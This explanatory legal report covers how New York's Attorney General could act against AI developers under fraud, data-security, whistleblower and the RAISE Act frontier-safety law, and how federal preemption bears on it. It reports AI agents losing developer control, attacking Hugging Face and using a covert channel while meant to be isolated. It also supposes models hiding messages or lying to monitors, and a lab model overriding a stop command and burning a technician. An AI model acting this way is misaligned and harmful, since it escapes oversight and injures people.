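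The complaint also shows why an attorney general might want information from insiders. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. An employee who knew what records the company kept could make it much harder for the company to respond that way.

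James could copy the deception argument under Section 63(12), and it would probably be her best claim if OpenAI made the same assurances to New Yorkers. A nuisance claim would be riskier because of the First Department's decision in the gun manufacturers' case, but she could distinguish that case because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face and no outside criminal was involved.

### What the SHIELD Act protects

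The hacking laws punish intruders, while the SHIELD Act, passed in 2019, applies to businesses that hold private information about New York residents, including those that are hacked. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the Act's duties would fall mainly on the companies whose data the agents reached, not on the company that ran the agents.

The Act covers information that identifies a person, combined with any of the following:

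- a Social Security number
- a driver's license or state identification number
- a bank account or payment card number that someone could use to get into the account
- biometric information, such as a fingerprint used to confirm identity
- medical or health insurance information, which lawmakers added from March 2025

An email address or username also counts if the password or security answer for the account is exposed with it. Encrypted data generally does not count unless the intruder also gets the key.

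Chatbot conversations are not on the list, so an embarrassing leaked chat about a user's marriage would probably fall outside the Act. A chat about the user's diagnosis could be covered if it was stored with the user's name. A worker who reports exposed chat logs should therefore say what kinds of information users typed, because James may otherwise be unable to tell whether the Act applies.

### The security that companies must provide

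A business must have reasonable safeguards, and the Act gives examples of three kinds:

- **Administrative:** putting someone in charge of security, identifying risks, training staff and choosing contractors that can protect the data
- **Technical:** assessing the design of networks and software, detecting and responding to attacks, and regularly testing the main controls
- **Physical:** protecting stored data from intruders and destroying it within a reasonable time once the business no longer needs it

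Small businesses can adopt simpler measures that suit their size and the sensitivity of their data. Companies that comply with certain other security rules, such as the federal rules for health records, count as complying with this part of the Act.

James can act before a breach occurs. If an AI company gives data labelers access to customers' identity documents and never cancels the accounts of labelers who leave, it may already be violating the Act. An employee who reports this can help prevent a theft. The employee does not have to show that anyone at the company meant to expose the data, so this is a far simpler case for James than one about a rogue agent.

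### How quickly a company must report a breach

A breach includes unauthorized access to private information, even if nobody copies it. Since December 2024, a company has had to notify affected residents as quickly as possible and within 30 days of discovering the breach. The police can ask for a delay if notices would interfere with an investigation.

The company must also notify the Attorney General and other state agencies. A business that stores data for someone else must tell the owner about a breach immediately. An exception covers accidental disclosures by authorized people that are unlikely to cause harm, but the company must document its judgment that harm is unlikely.

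Companies normally tell James about breaches themselves, so workers are most useful when managers decide not to report one. Evidence of when the company discovered the breach is particularly important. If an engineer messaged her manager about the intrusion on 1 March, that message would undermine the company's claim that it learned of the breach in May.

### Penalties for one example breach

The Act has separate penalties for late or missing notices and for poor security. If a company knowingly or recklessly fails to notify people, a judge can impose a penalty of $5,000 or up to $20 per missing notice, whichever is greater, capped at $250,000. The judge can also award actual losses to people who did not get a notice. Poor security counts as a violation of Section 349, so the same penalty of up to $5,000 per violation applies.

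Suppose an intruder steals the email addresses and passwords of a chatbot's 40,000 New York subscribers. The company's managers find out and decide to tell nobody. James's investigators then discover that the company had never tested its security.

| Violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing notices | 40,000 × $20 = $800,000, reduced to the cap | $250,000 |
| Poor security, if the judge counts each subscriber | 40,000 × $5,000 | $200 million |
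| Poor security, if the judge counts one violation | 1 × $5,000 | $5,000 |

The theoretical maximum is therefore $200.25 million, but it would be only $255,000 if the judge treated the poor security as one violation. The penalty for missing notices reaches its cap at 12,500 people, so a company that hides a breach affecting a million New Yorkers faces the same maximum for those notices as one that hides a breach affecting 12,500. The cap does not limit compensation for customers' losses.

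### What companies have paid

Settlements give a better idea of what a company is likely to pay. In 2022, the supermarket chain Wegmans paid $400,000 after it left customers' information open to the public in online storage. A security researcher had found the information and told the company, much like the outside researcher in the earlier discussion of Section 740.

In November 2024, the car insurers GEICO and Travelers agreed to pay $11.3 million to settle investigations by James and the Department of Financial Services. Hackers had taken driver's license numbers from their insurance quoting systems, and some used the numbers from GEICO to file false unemployment claims. James announced settlements with eight more car insurers in October 2025 over similar thefts.

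| Settlement | New Yorkers affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegmans (2022) | More than 830,000 | $400,000 | About $0.48 |
| GEICO and Travelers (2024) | About 120,000 | $11.3 million | About $94 |
| Eight car insurers (2025) | More than 825,000 | $14.2 million | About $17 |

At these rates, the chatbot company in the example would pay about $19,000 to $3.8 million. The range is wide because the parties negotiate each settlement amount, and evidence of fraud against the victims probably increases that amount. Companies that settle usually also promise to improve their security, for example through better monitoring and regular tests.

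### If someone steals the model

Model weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a thief could run the stolen model without the developer's safeguards. But weights are not private information about New York residents. If an intruder copied only the weights, the SHIELD Act would probably not require the company to notify anyone, and James probably could not use the Act to sue over the weak security that allowed the theft.

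James might have an argument if the model had memorized private information. Researchers have shown that language models can sometimes reproduce names, addresses and other details from their training data. She could say that anyone with the weights has access to that information. The company would answer that the weights are not a database and that nobody knows what a thief could extract. Her argument would be much more persuasive if the model had produced real people's Social Security numbers in the company's own tests.

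The hacking laws apply to the theft of unreleased model weights. New York's crime of computer trespass covers secret material that gives its owner a competitive advantage, a description that fits them well. But the developer would be the victim, and the law would not require it to improve its security.

An engineer who worries that her employer guards its model weights badly should therefore check whether the problem falls under a law James can enforce. If the same servers hold customers' payment details, the weak security may violate the SHIELD Act. If the company has told customers or investors that its weights are secure against sophisticated hackers, and its own tests show otherwise, James may be able to sue for fraud. From January 2027, large developers will also have duties under the RAISE Act relating to the security of their weights and some weight thefts.

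## What will the RAISE Act let her enforce from January 2027?

From 1 January 2027, James can sue a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework, hides a critical safety incident, withholds a required document or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not ban dangerous models, and its penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, although Section 63(12) may let James sue them.

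### From a ban to a disclosure law

The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have given James more power. That version, published by the New York State Senate, would have let her sue a developer for releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report safety incidents directly to her office, show her their safety protocols almost unredacted, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. She could have sought injunctions and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

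Governor Hochul objected in her December 2025 signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly wanted a flat penalty of $1 million, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the negotiators settled on penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

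In the findings of the final text, Senate Bill 8828, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information (New York State Senate, 2026). The Act makes publishing them compulsory, so James's new power is mainly over developers that fail to disclose information, mislead people or break their own safety promises.

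### Which developers does the Act cover?

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Later training counts toward the total, so if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and another 3 × 10^25 to refine the model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act applies.

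A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained, or started to train, such a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, businesses that only use, host or build on other companies' models do not count. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model is probably outside the Act too, because the definition depends on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

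A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so the test for 2027 uses 2026 revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue is not large under this test. The June 2025 bill would have treated it as large once it had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. That bill also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, but the final Act does not mention them.

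The Act names no companies, as Bot Mutiny observed. A worker who is unsure whether it covers their employer can check the list of registered developers that DIGIT must publish, although the list will not include companies that failed to register.

The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

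### What are catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents?

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
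- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A developer whose model helps users grow a dangerous pathogen would probably rely on this exclusion, so an engineer who reports the model should explain what it provides beyond published sources. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

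There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **A catastrophic risk that comes true:** harm results from it.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

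Only deception can count as a critical safety incident before any harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's most advanced model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not count.

The Act is unclear about whether a catastrophic risk has come true when the harm falls short of a catastrophe. If police stopped an attack that could have killed hundreds after it had injured only ten people, James could argue that the harm resulted from a catastrophic risk, while the developer would answer that no catastrophe happened. DIGIT could address the question in its rules.

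A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which fell below California's similar reporting threshold, would be another difficult case. The best argument for reporting it would be that the AI agents involved were deceptive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents found an unintended way to communicate when they were supposed to stay isolated from one another. The test measured hacking skills, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But a developer could say that agents that use an overlooked channel have not deceived anyone. An employee who had seen agents hide messages or give monitors false answers could provide evidence of deception.

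### What must developers do?

| Duty | Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Review it every year, and publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about the model, including its intended uses and restrictions; large ones must also summarize their risk assessments | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model |
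| Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents to DIGIT | Within 72 hours |
| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Tell the police or another appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |
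| Truthful statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management; large ones must not mislead people about following their frameworks | At all times |

The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights. An engineer who knows that her employer ignores those protections can report a violation even if nobody has stolen the weights.

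Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the Act does not require any specific test. Each company can therefore choose how much to promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little. The main limit is that the framework must describe the company's approach "in detail", so James could argue that a page of generalities does not comply.

A large developer's transparency report must summarize the results of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the company can still release the model, but it cannot simply omit that result. The company may redact details when necessary to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, among other things. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow,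 and keep the original text for five years. An insider may know whether the company redacted dangerous instructions or only an embarrassing conclusion.

### What can James sue over?

Section 1427 allows James to seek a civil penalty when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits
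- fails to report an incident as required
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The section sets no daily penalty, so a company that hides an incident for a year faces the same cap as one that hides it for a week, unless a judge finds more than one violation.

Gluck lists injunctions among James's remedies, but the final Section 1427 authorizes only monetary remedies. Private individuals, including customers and injured people, cannot sue under the Act, even if James decides not to.

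The ban on false statements covers some claims that consumer and securities laws may miss. If a large developer falsely told a journalist that it tested every model for biological risks, James would have to show that the statement was materially false and concerned catastrophic risk, but not that it might have misled a consumer or investor. The developer would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Section 63(12) has no such defense for fraud, so James may want to sue under both laws when customers were told the same thing.

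### An incident that the company never reports

Suppose a large developer uses a frontier model internally to run laboratory equipment. On Saturday 2 January 2027, the model overrides a stop command and a technician is badly burned. At 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January, an engineer shows her manager logs that make clear what happened, so the company has now discovered a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

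The company must report the incident to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January. If the equipment is still running and could seriously injure someone else, the company must also tell an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 5 January.

The managers might say they were still investigating and had not yet decided whether the event qualified. The Act gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The section on registration includes the words "whichever occurs earlier", but this provision does not, so the company could argue that the later date applies. James would reply that a company could then avoid the duty by never reaching a conclusion, which would make the words about reasonable belief useless. James's reading is more convincing, and the engineer's dated message to her manager would show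 when the 72 hours began.

The company never reports the incident. In March it breaks the Act again when managers release a new model after three days of testing, although its framework promises that outside biologists will test each one for two weeks. James sues over both violations together.

| How the judge counts the violations | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The March release is a later violation | $1 million + $3 million | $4 million |
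| Both are first violations, because no court had found one before | $1 million + $1 million | $2 million |
| The larger penalties from the June 2025 bill, for comparison | $10 million + $30 million | $40 million |

The Act does not state whether a court must rule on the first violation before the higher cap applies. The simpler reading is that the March release is "subsequent" because it came later. If the company also falsely claimed on its website that it had followed the framework, the maximum total penalty could rise by $3 million to $7 million.

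Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $4 million penalty would be less than three days' revenue. Bad publicity and the demands of an investigation might worry its managers more.

The dates also affect what the engineer can report. If she complains to James on Wednesday 6 January, the 72-hour deadline will not have passed, so she should describe the continuing danger as well as her fear that the company will stay silent. From Thursday morning she can report an actual violation.

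If the technician had been burned on 30 December instead, the company could argue that the Act does not cover incidents that happened before it took effect. James could answer that the duty to report arose on 4 January, when the company learned the facts. No court has considered the question.

### Where insider evidence matters most

Anyone can see whether a developer has published a framework, but hardly anyone outside the company can see whether its staff follow it. In the example, the public would know that the company had promised two weeks of outside testing. Its transparency report might truthfully state that outside biologists took part, but only the people involved would know that the biologists had three days.

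A worker can help James by matching each broken promise to a record. For the March release, the records could be the biologists' contract, the date they received access to the model and the message in which a manager shortened the test. James does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the framework, because the good-faith defense covers only statements.

The company might claim it had changed the framework before the release. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so a company that weakened its testing rule on 1 February 2027 could wait until 3 March to tell the public. The Act does not specify which version the company must follow in the meantime. If managers wrote the change after releasing the model and backdated it, a worker who had seen the drafts could expose the false date.

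Insiders are even more important when a company uses a model only internally, because the public may never learn that the model exists. Narayan points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. DIGIT receives only a summary of any risk assessment the developer has done, so there may be nothing to summarize if the developer skipped the assessment. But the framework must explain how the company assesses these risks, so an employee who knows that nobody did the promised assessment can report a violation.

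### Can she act against smaller frontier developers?

The Act requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but Section 1427 penalizes only large developers. The law firm Davis Polk points out that smaller developers face no penalty for false statements. The same wording also leaves them without a penalty for hiding an incident or failing to publish a transparency report.

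If the laboratory in the example had revenue of $80 million instead of more than $500 million, it would still have broken the law by hiding the technician's injury, but the Act sets no penalty in that case.

James could try using Section 63(12), and the RAISE Act's savings clause supports that approach. A weeks-long failure to report is arguably persistent illegality, so she might not have to wait for a second incident.

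The laboratory would respond that lawmakers deliberately named large developers in the penalty clause, and that James should not use a general law to override that choice. The objection is serious but not decisive, because lawmakers also chose to impose the reporting duty on every frontier developer, and that duty would mean little if nobody could enforce it. A judge could respect both choices by ordering the laboratory to file its report without imposing the RAISE Act's penalties. No court has ruled on the question.

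An order is also the most James could expect in many of these cases. An unreported injury may not have cost any customer money or earned the laboratory anything, so there might be no losses to repay or profits to give up. If a small developer lied to customers about its safety tests, she could sue for fraud without relying on the RAISE Act.

Section 63(12) might also let her get an injunction against a large developer. The company would point out that lawmakers removed injunctions from the bill, but they left Section 63(12) unchanged, and removing a remedy from one law does not usually cancel it in another.

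### How DIGIT's role differs from hers

James takes developers to court, while DIGIT supervises them day to day by receiving incident reports and risk summaries, writing rules and keeping the register. DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, used to run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler.

Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Each must file a disclosure statement listing its business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts for government inquiries. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes. Developers also share the cost of administering the Act.

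DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information, after giving it notice and a hearing. If a developer that should have registered by 1 January waited until 1 April, the fine could reach $90,000, plus any unpaid share of the costs. James could probably also seek up to $1 million, because the disclosure statement is a document the Act requires the company to send. The Act makes DIGIT's fines additional to other penalties.

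DIGIT's power to write rules may matter more than its fines. It can consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, may try to take a similar lead on AI. California's law gives its agency no comparable power. If DIGIT required more detailed documents, James could more easily prove that a company had broken the Act.

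DIGIT can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of New York's. Davis Polk found no such standard. If DIGIT approved one later, a developer that chose it and failed to comply would still violate the RAISE Act.

### What the ASSET Unit will do

The ASSET Unit will investigate possible violations of the RAISE Act, along with many other responsibilities. StateScoop reports that it will also help enforce a law requiring chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* lists rules on intimate images and AI performers in advertisements, and a law on unsafe chatbot features for children that takes effect in June 2027. The unit will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology and develop policy proposals.

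With such a broad mandate, James's office may focus on scams and harm to children, which have identifiable victims, and have little time for skipped tests that have not yet hurt anyone. The Act makes developers pay for the Department of Financial Services' work but does not mention money for her office.

### Is the Act strong enough?

Hochul, quoted by Davis Polk, called the final Act "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies, welcomed its alignment with California's law because this would reduce conflicting state rules and make expectations clearer. The White House objected that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation.

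At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stronger version, the RAISE Act 2.0, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, which would bring in well-funded laboratories with little revenue. State-licensed examiners would check developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power companies use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

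Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now learn about many risks only from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up, sometimes losing their careers as a result. The current Act will make more of those disclosures compulsory, but the companies will still write them. Licensed examiners would make the state less dependent on whistleblowers but would not replace them, because an examiner can overlook a test or a model that the company does not mention.

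The bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities, which could include restricting a model's release in New York. James could then act on the engineer's warning about a pathogen even if the company had told the truth and followed its framework. Like the bills to rewrite Section 740, this one will lapse at the end of December unless lawmakers pass it.

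## Do these laws reach beyond New York, and can federal policy block them?

Section 740 generally protects people who work in New York, so an engineer in San Francisco probably cannot rely on it even if her employer has its headquarters in Manhattan. James's powers over companies extend beyond the state, because a developer based elsewhere can still deceive New Yorkers or expose their data. As of early December 2026, no federal law blocked the RAISE Act. The main proposal in Congress would stop New York from enforcing much of the act for three years, but would probably not affect the state's general fraud, data security and employment laws.

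### Does Section 740 cover remote workers?

Section 740's definitions of "employee" and "employer", as reproduced by Justia, do not mention where the work takes place. Judges presume that a New York statute does not apply outside the state unless its text states otherwise. The First Department applied this presumption in *Rodriguez v. KGA Inc* (2017) to reject wage claims by people who had worked entirely outside New York.

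The same court took a similar view of retaliation claims in *Kingston v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020). Michael Lee worked from his home in Texas, but his managers and most of his clients were in New York. He sued under Section 215 of the Labor Law, which protects workers who complain about violations of that law. The judges dismissed his claim because it was "premised almost exclusively on work performed outside of this State". A federal judge in Manhattan reached the same result in *Dittes v. ChargeAfter USA, Inc*, where a sales director in Oklahoma had a supervisor in New York and had visited the state once or twice.

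Unlike those two cases, *Pickering*, the Teladoc dispute mentioned earlier, was about Section 740. Joseph Pickering worked mainly from his home in Delaware. He said he spent about a week each quarter in New York before a promotion and went there less regularly afterward. Teladoc also brought him to its New York office for an interview about his ethics complaint. In October 2025, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware recommended letting his claim continue because he had plausibly alleged that he "labored" in New York.

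The amount of travel may explain the different results. Lee spent four to nine days a year in New York, while Pickering's quarterly visits would have totaled about 20 working days. But *Kingston* carries more weight, because a New York appeals court decided it, whereas the Delaware magistrate judge only made a recommendation on an early motion. A remote worker who wants to use Section 740 should keep travel records and note any meeting in New York about her report or dismissal.

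Judges are more flexible about New York's discrimination laws, which apply if the conduct had an impact in the state. In 2025, a New York state court let a touring actor sue a production company based in New York City, quoting an earlier ruling about the "diaspora of remote workers" employed by New York firms. An AI worker could argue that judges should be as flexible with Section 740. That argument would be difficult because judges must read the discrimination laws broadly, while some decisions call for a strict reading of Section 740.

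Working from home in another state does not necessarily change which state's law applies. John Rosen's employer hired him for its New York office, and he began working from his New Jersey home only because of the pandemic. In *Rosen v Zionist Org. of Am* (2024), the First Department ruled that he could not use New Jersey's whistleblower law. An engineer based in Manhattan could cite that decision to argue that she still counts as working in New York when she works from home in New Jersey, although the court did not consider Section 740.

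### Three engineers

The conclusions below are inferences from these cases. Each engineer has reported a suspected violation to James.

| Engineer | Does Section 740 cover her? | What else might protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| Works in Manhattan | Very probably, even if the company's headquarters are in California | Federal laws, if she also reported to the right recipient |
| Works in San Francisco for a New York employer | Probably not, unless she regularly works in New York | California law |
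| Works in San Francisco for a company that only sells in New York | Almost certainly not | California law |

The question is where the third engineer works, and her job is in California. The company's New York customers don't change that, and neither does her decision to report to a New York office, although James can read her complaint and act on it.

Whether California's employment laws apply depends on how closely the work is connected with the state (Aceves, 2024, *Golden State boundaries*). An engineer who lives and works in San Francisco has the strongest possible connection. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected violations of state or federal law to a government agency, even if they did not warn a supervisor first. The section does not limit "government agency" to California's own, so a report to James may qualify, but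 the engineer would be safer if she also sent it to California's attorney general. Unlike New York's Section 740, Section 1102.5 generally does not cover reports of a public danger that breaks no law. SB 53 fills part of that gap for safety staff at frontier developers.

### Which companies can James take to court?

A New York court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, to hear a case. It has that power over a company incorporated or headquartered in the state, whatever the case is about. James can sue a company based elsewhere if the case arises from its dealings with New York.

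People outside New York may have to defend a Section 740 lawsuit there even if they have had little contact with the state. In *Kovacs v AudioEye, Inc* (2025), David Kovacs, a New York resident, sued his employer, AudioEye, and its chairman, who lived in Texas. The judge ruled that the chairman had to answer in New York because he had regularly called and emailed Kovacs there about work. Under the state's "long-arm" statute, one deliberate transaction can be enough for jurisdiction if the claim is closely related to it, even if the defendant never enters the state. Kovacs still lost his retaliation claim because he had not alleged that he told anyone specifically what he thought was illegal.

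A San Francisco developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers could hardly deny doing business in New York. At the start of a case, James needs to make only a "sufficient start" in showing jurisdiction. The First Department applied that standard in 2020, when she was investigating iFinex, a foreign cryptocurrency company.

Jurisdiction lets James bring the company to court, but she must also show that the law she is using covers what it did:

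- **Section 349:** the consumer must have been deceived in a transaction in New York, as the state's highest court ruled in *Goshen* (2002). A false promise on a website counts for a subscriber in Buffalo but not for one in Dallas.
- **SHIELD Act:** the Act covers any business that holds New York residents' private information, wherever the business is.
- **Martin Act:** the fraud must involve securities offered or sold in New York or from it.
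- **Section 63(12):** the section does not name a place, but a judge would expect the fraud or illegality to have a real connection with the state.

An engineer in California can therefore make a complaint more useful by explaining its connection to New York, for example that a hospital in Albany bought the model or that investors in Manhattan heard the false claim about testing.

### When is a model "in" New York?

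The RAISE Act covers a frontier model if a company develops, deploys or operates it in New York, even if it does so only "in part". A model trained in Texas by a Californian company is deployed partly in New York if the company offers it to customers there, so the Act probably covers every large developer with a national product.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. If a developer trains one in California and only its Californian staff use it, the Act probably does not apply, even if the developer sells other models in New York. If researchers in the company's Manhattan office use the same model remotely, James could argue that it is operating partly in New York. The company would answer that a model operates where its servers are. James's reading fits the words "in part" better, but no court has ruled on it. A worker who knows which offices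 have access to an unreleased model could settle whether the state has any power over it.

### Can New York regulate safety work in California?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and judges infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could argue that New York is violating it by controlling how a laboratory in California tests its models.

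The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court let the law stand and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses behave elsewhere. The RAISE Act also treats local and out-of-state developers alike, and it applies only if the model has some link to New York.

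The developer has a stronger case when the link to New York is slight. An order about a model that one New York employee had used twice would look much more like an attempt to regulate California than an order about a chatbot with a million users in New York would. Limits on computing power, which the RAISE Act 2.0 would allow, would also be easier to challenge than a duty to publish a document, because a company cannot train a model more slowly for New York alone.

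### What has Washington done to stop state AI laws?

Preemption, the rule that ended James's case against Amazon, requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make, so the president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 therefore works indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to put conditions on some broadband funding. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. Such a standard would threaten the RAISE Act more directly than anything else in the order, though New York could argue that Congress never gave the commission authority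 over AI safety.

Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, including what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, according to Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Levy adds that state lawmakers had retreated from broader bills, such as those on bias, in favor of narrower ones. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

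In August 2026 the Justice Department also supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) explains that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case between other parties. The department does not appear to have sued New York over the RAISE Act, but if a company challenged the act, the department could support that challenge in the same way.

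### What could Congress do?

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it did not become law.

The most detailed proposal since then is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House discussion draft that also contains whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released it on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State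 Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that leading developers would also face audits twice a year, and that other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

The White House was negotiating separately with Congress that month. *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it was prepared to support child safety legislation in return for limits on some state AI laws, but that the two sides had not agreed on a text. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October.

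The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, cannot preempt state law because it is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord could even help James, because a company that falsely tells customers it has hired an independent auditor may be committing fraud.

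| Federal measure | Effect on the RAISE Act | Effect on general fraud, security and employment law |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | None by itself, but it encourages lawsuits and federal rules that could block the Act | None |
| A successful constitutional lawsuit | Could block the whole Act or only some duties | Little or none |
| June 2026 House draft | Would probably suspend most of it for three years | Probably none |
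| September 2026 accord | None | None, though a broken promise could support a fraud case |

The prediction about the House draft depends on the word "targeting". The RAISE Act applies specifically to companies that train frontier models, so it targets AI development. Section 63(12), the SHIELD Act and Section 740 apply to supermarkets and banks as much as to AI companies. Under the draft, James could still sue a developer for lying about its tests, but she could not use Section 63(12) to enforce a RAISE Act duty that Congress had suspended. If the final bill instead banned "regulating AI" more broadly, it might raise doubts about ordinary fraud cases too.

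Workers would keep some protection even if federal law preempted the Act. Suppose an engineer in Manhattan reports in March 2027 that her employer has broken its safety framework, and a judge blocks the Act in May. Protection under Section 740 depends on what she reasonably believed when she reported, so the ruling should not defeat her claim. Someone who made the same report in June would be in a weaker position and should also describe any danger to the public.

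### Do compulsory safety disclosures violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people, including companies, to speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that the RAISE Act forces it to publish opinions on a disputed subject. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and a company that thinks the risk is imaginary must still explain in detail how it manages that risk. The federal government may make the same argument, because the December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information.

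The best precedent for the developer is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit blocked those requirements because they made companies state views on controversial questions. The court did not accept that calling the law a transparency measure was enough to make it constitutional.

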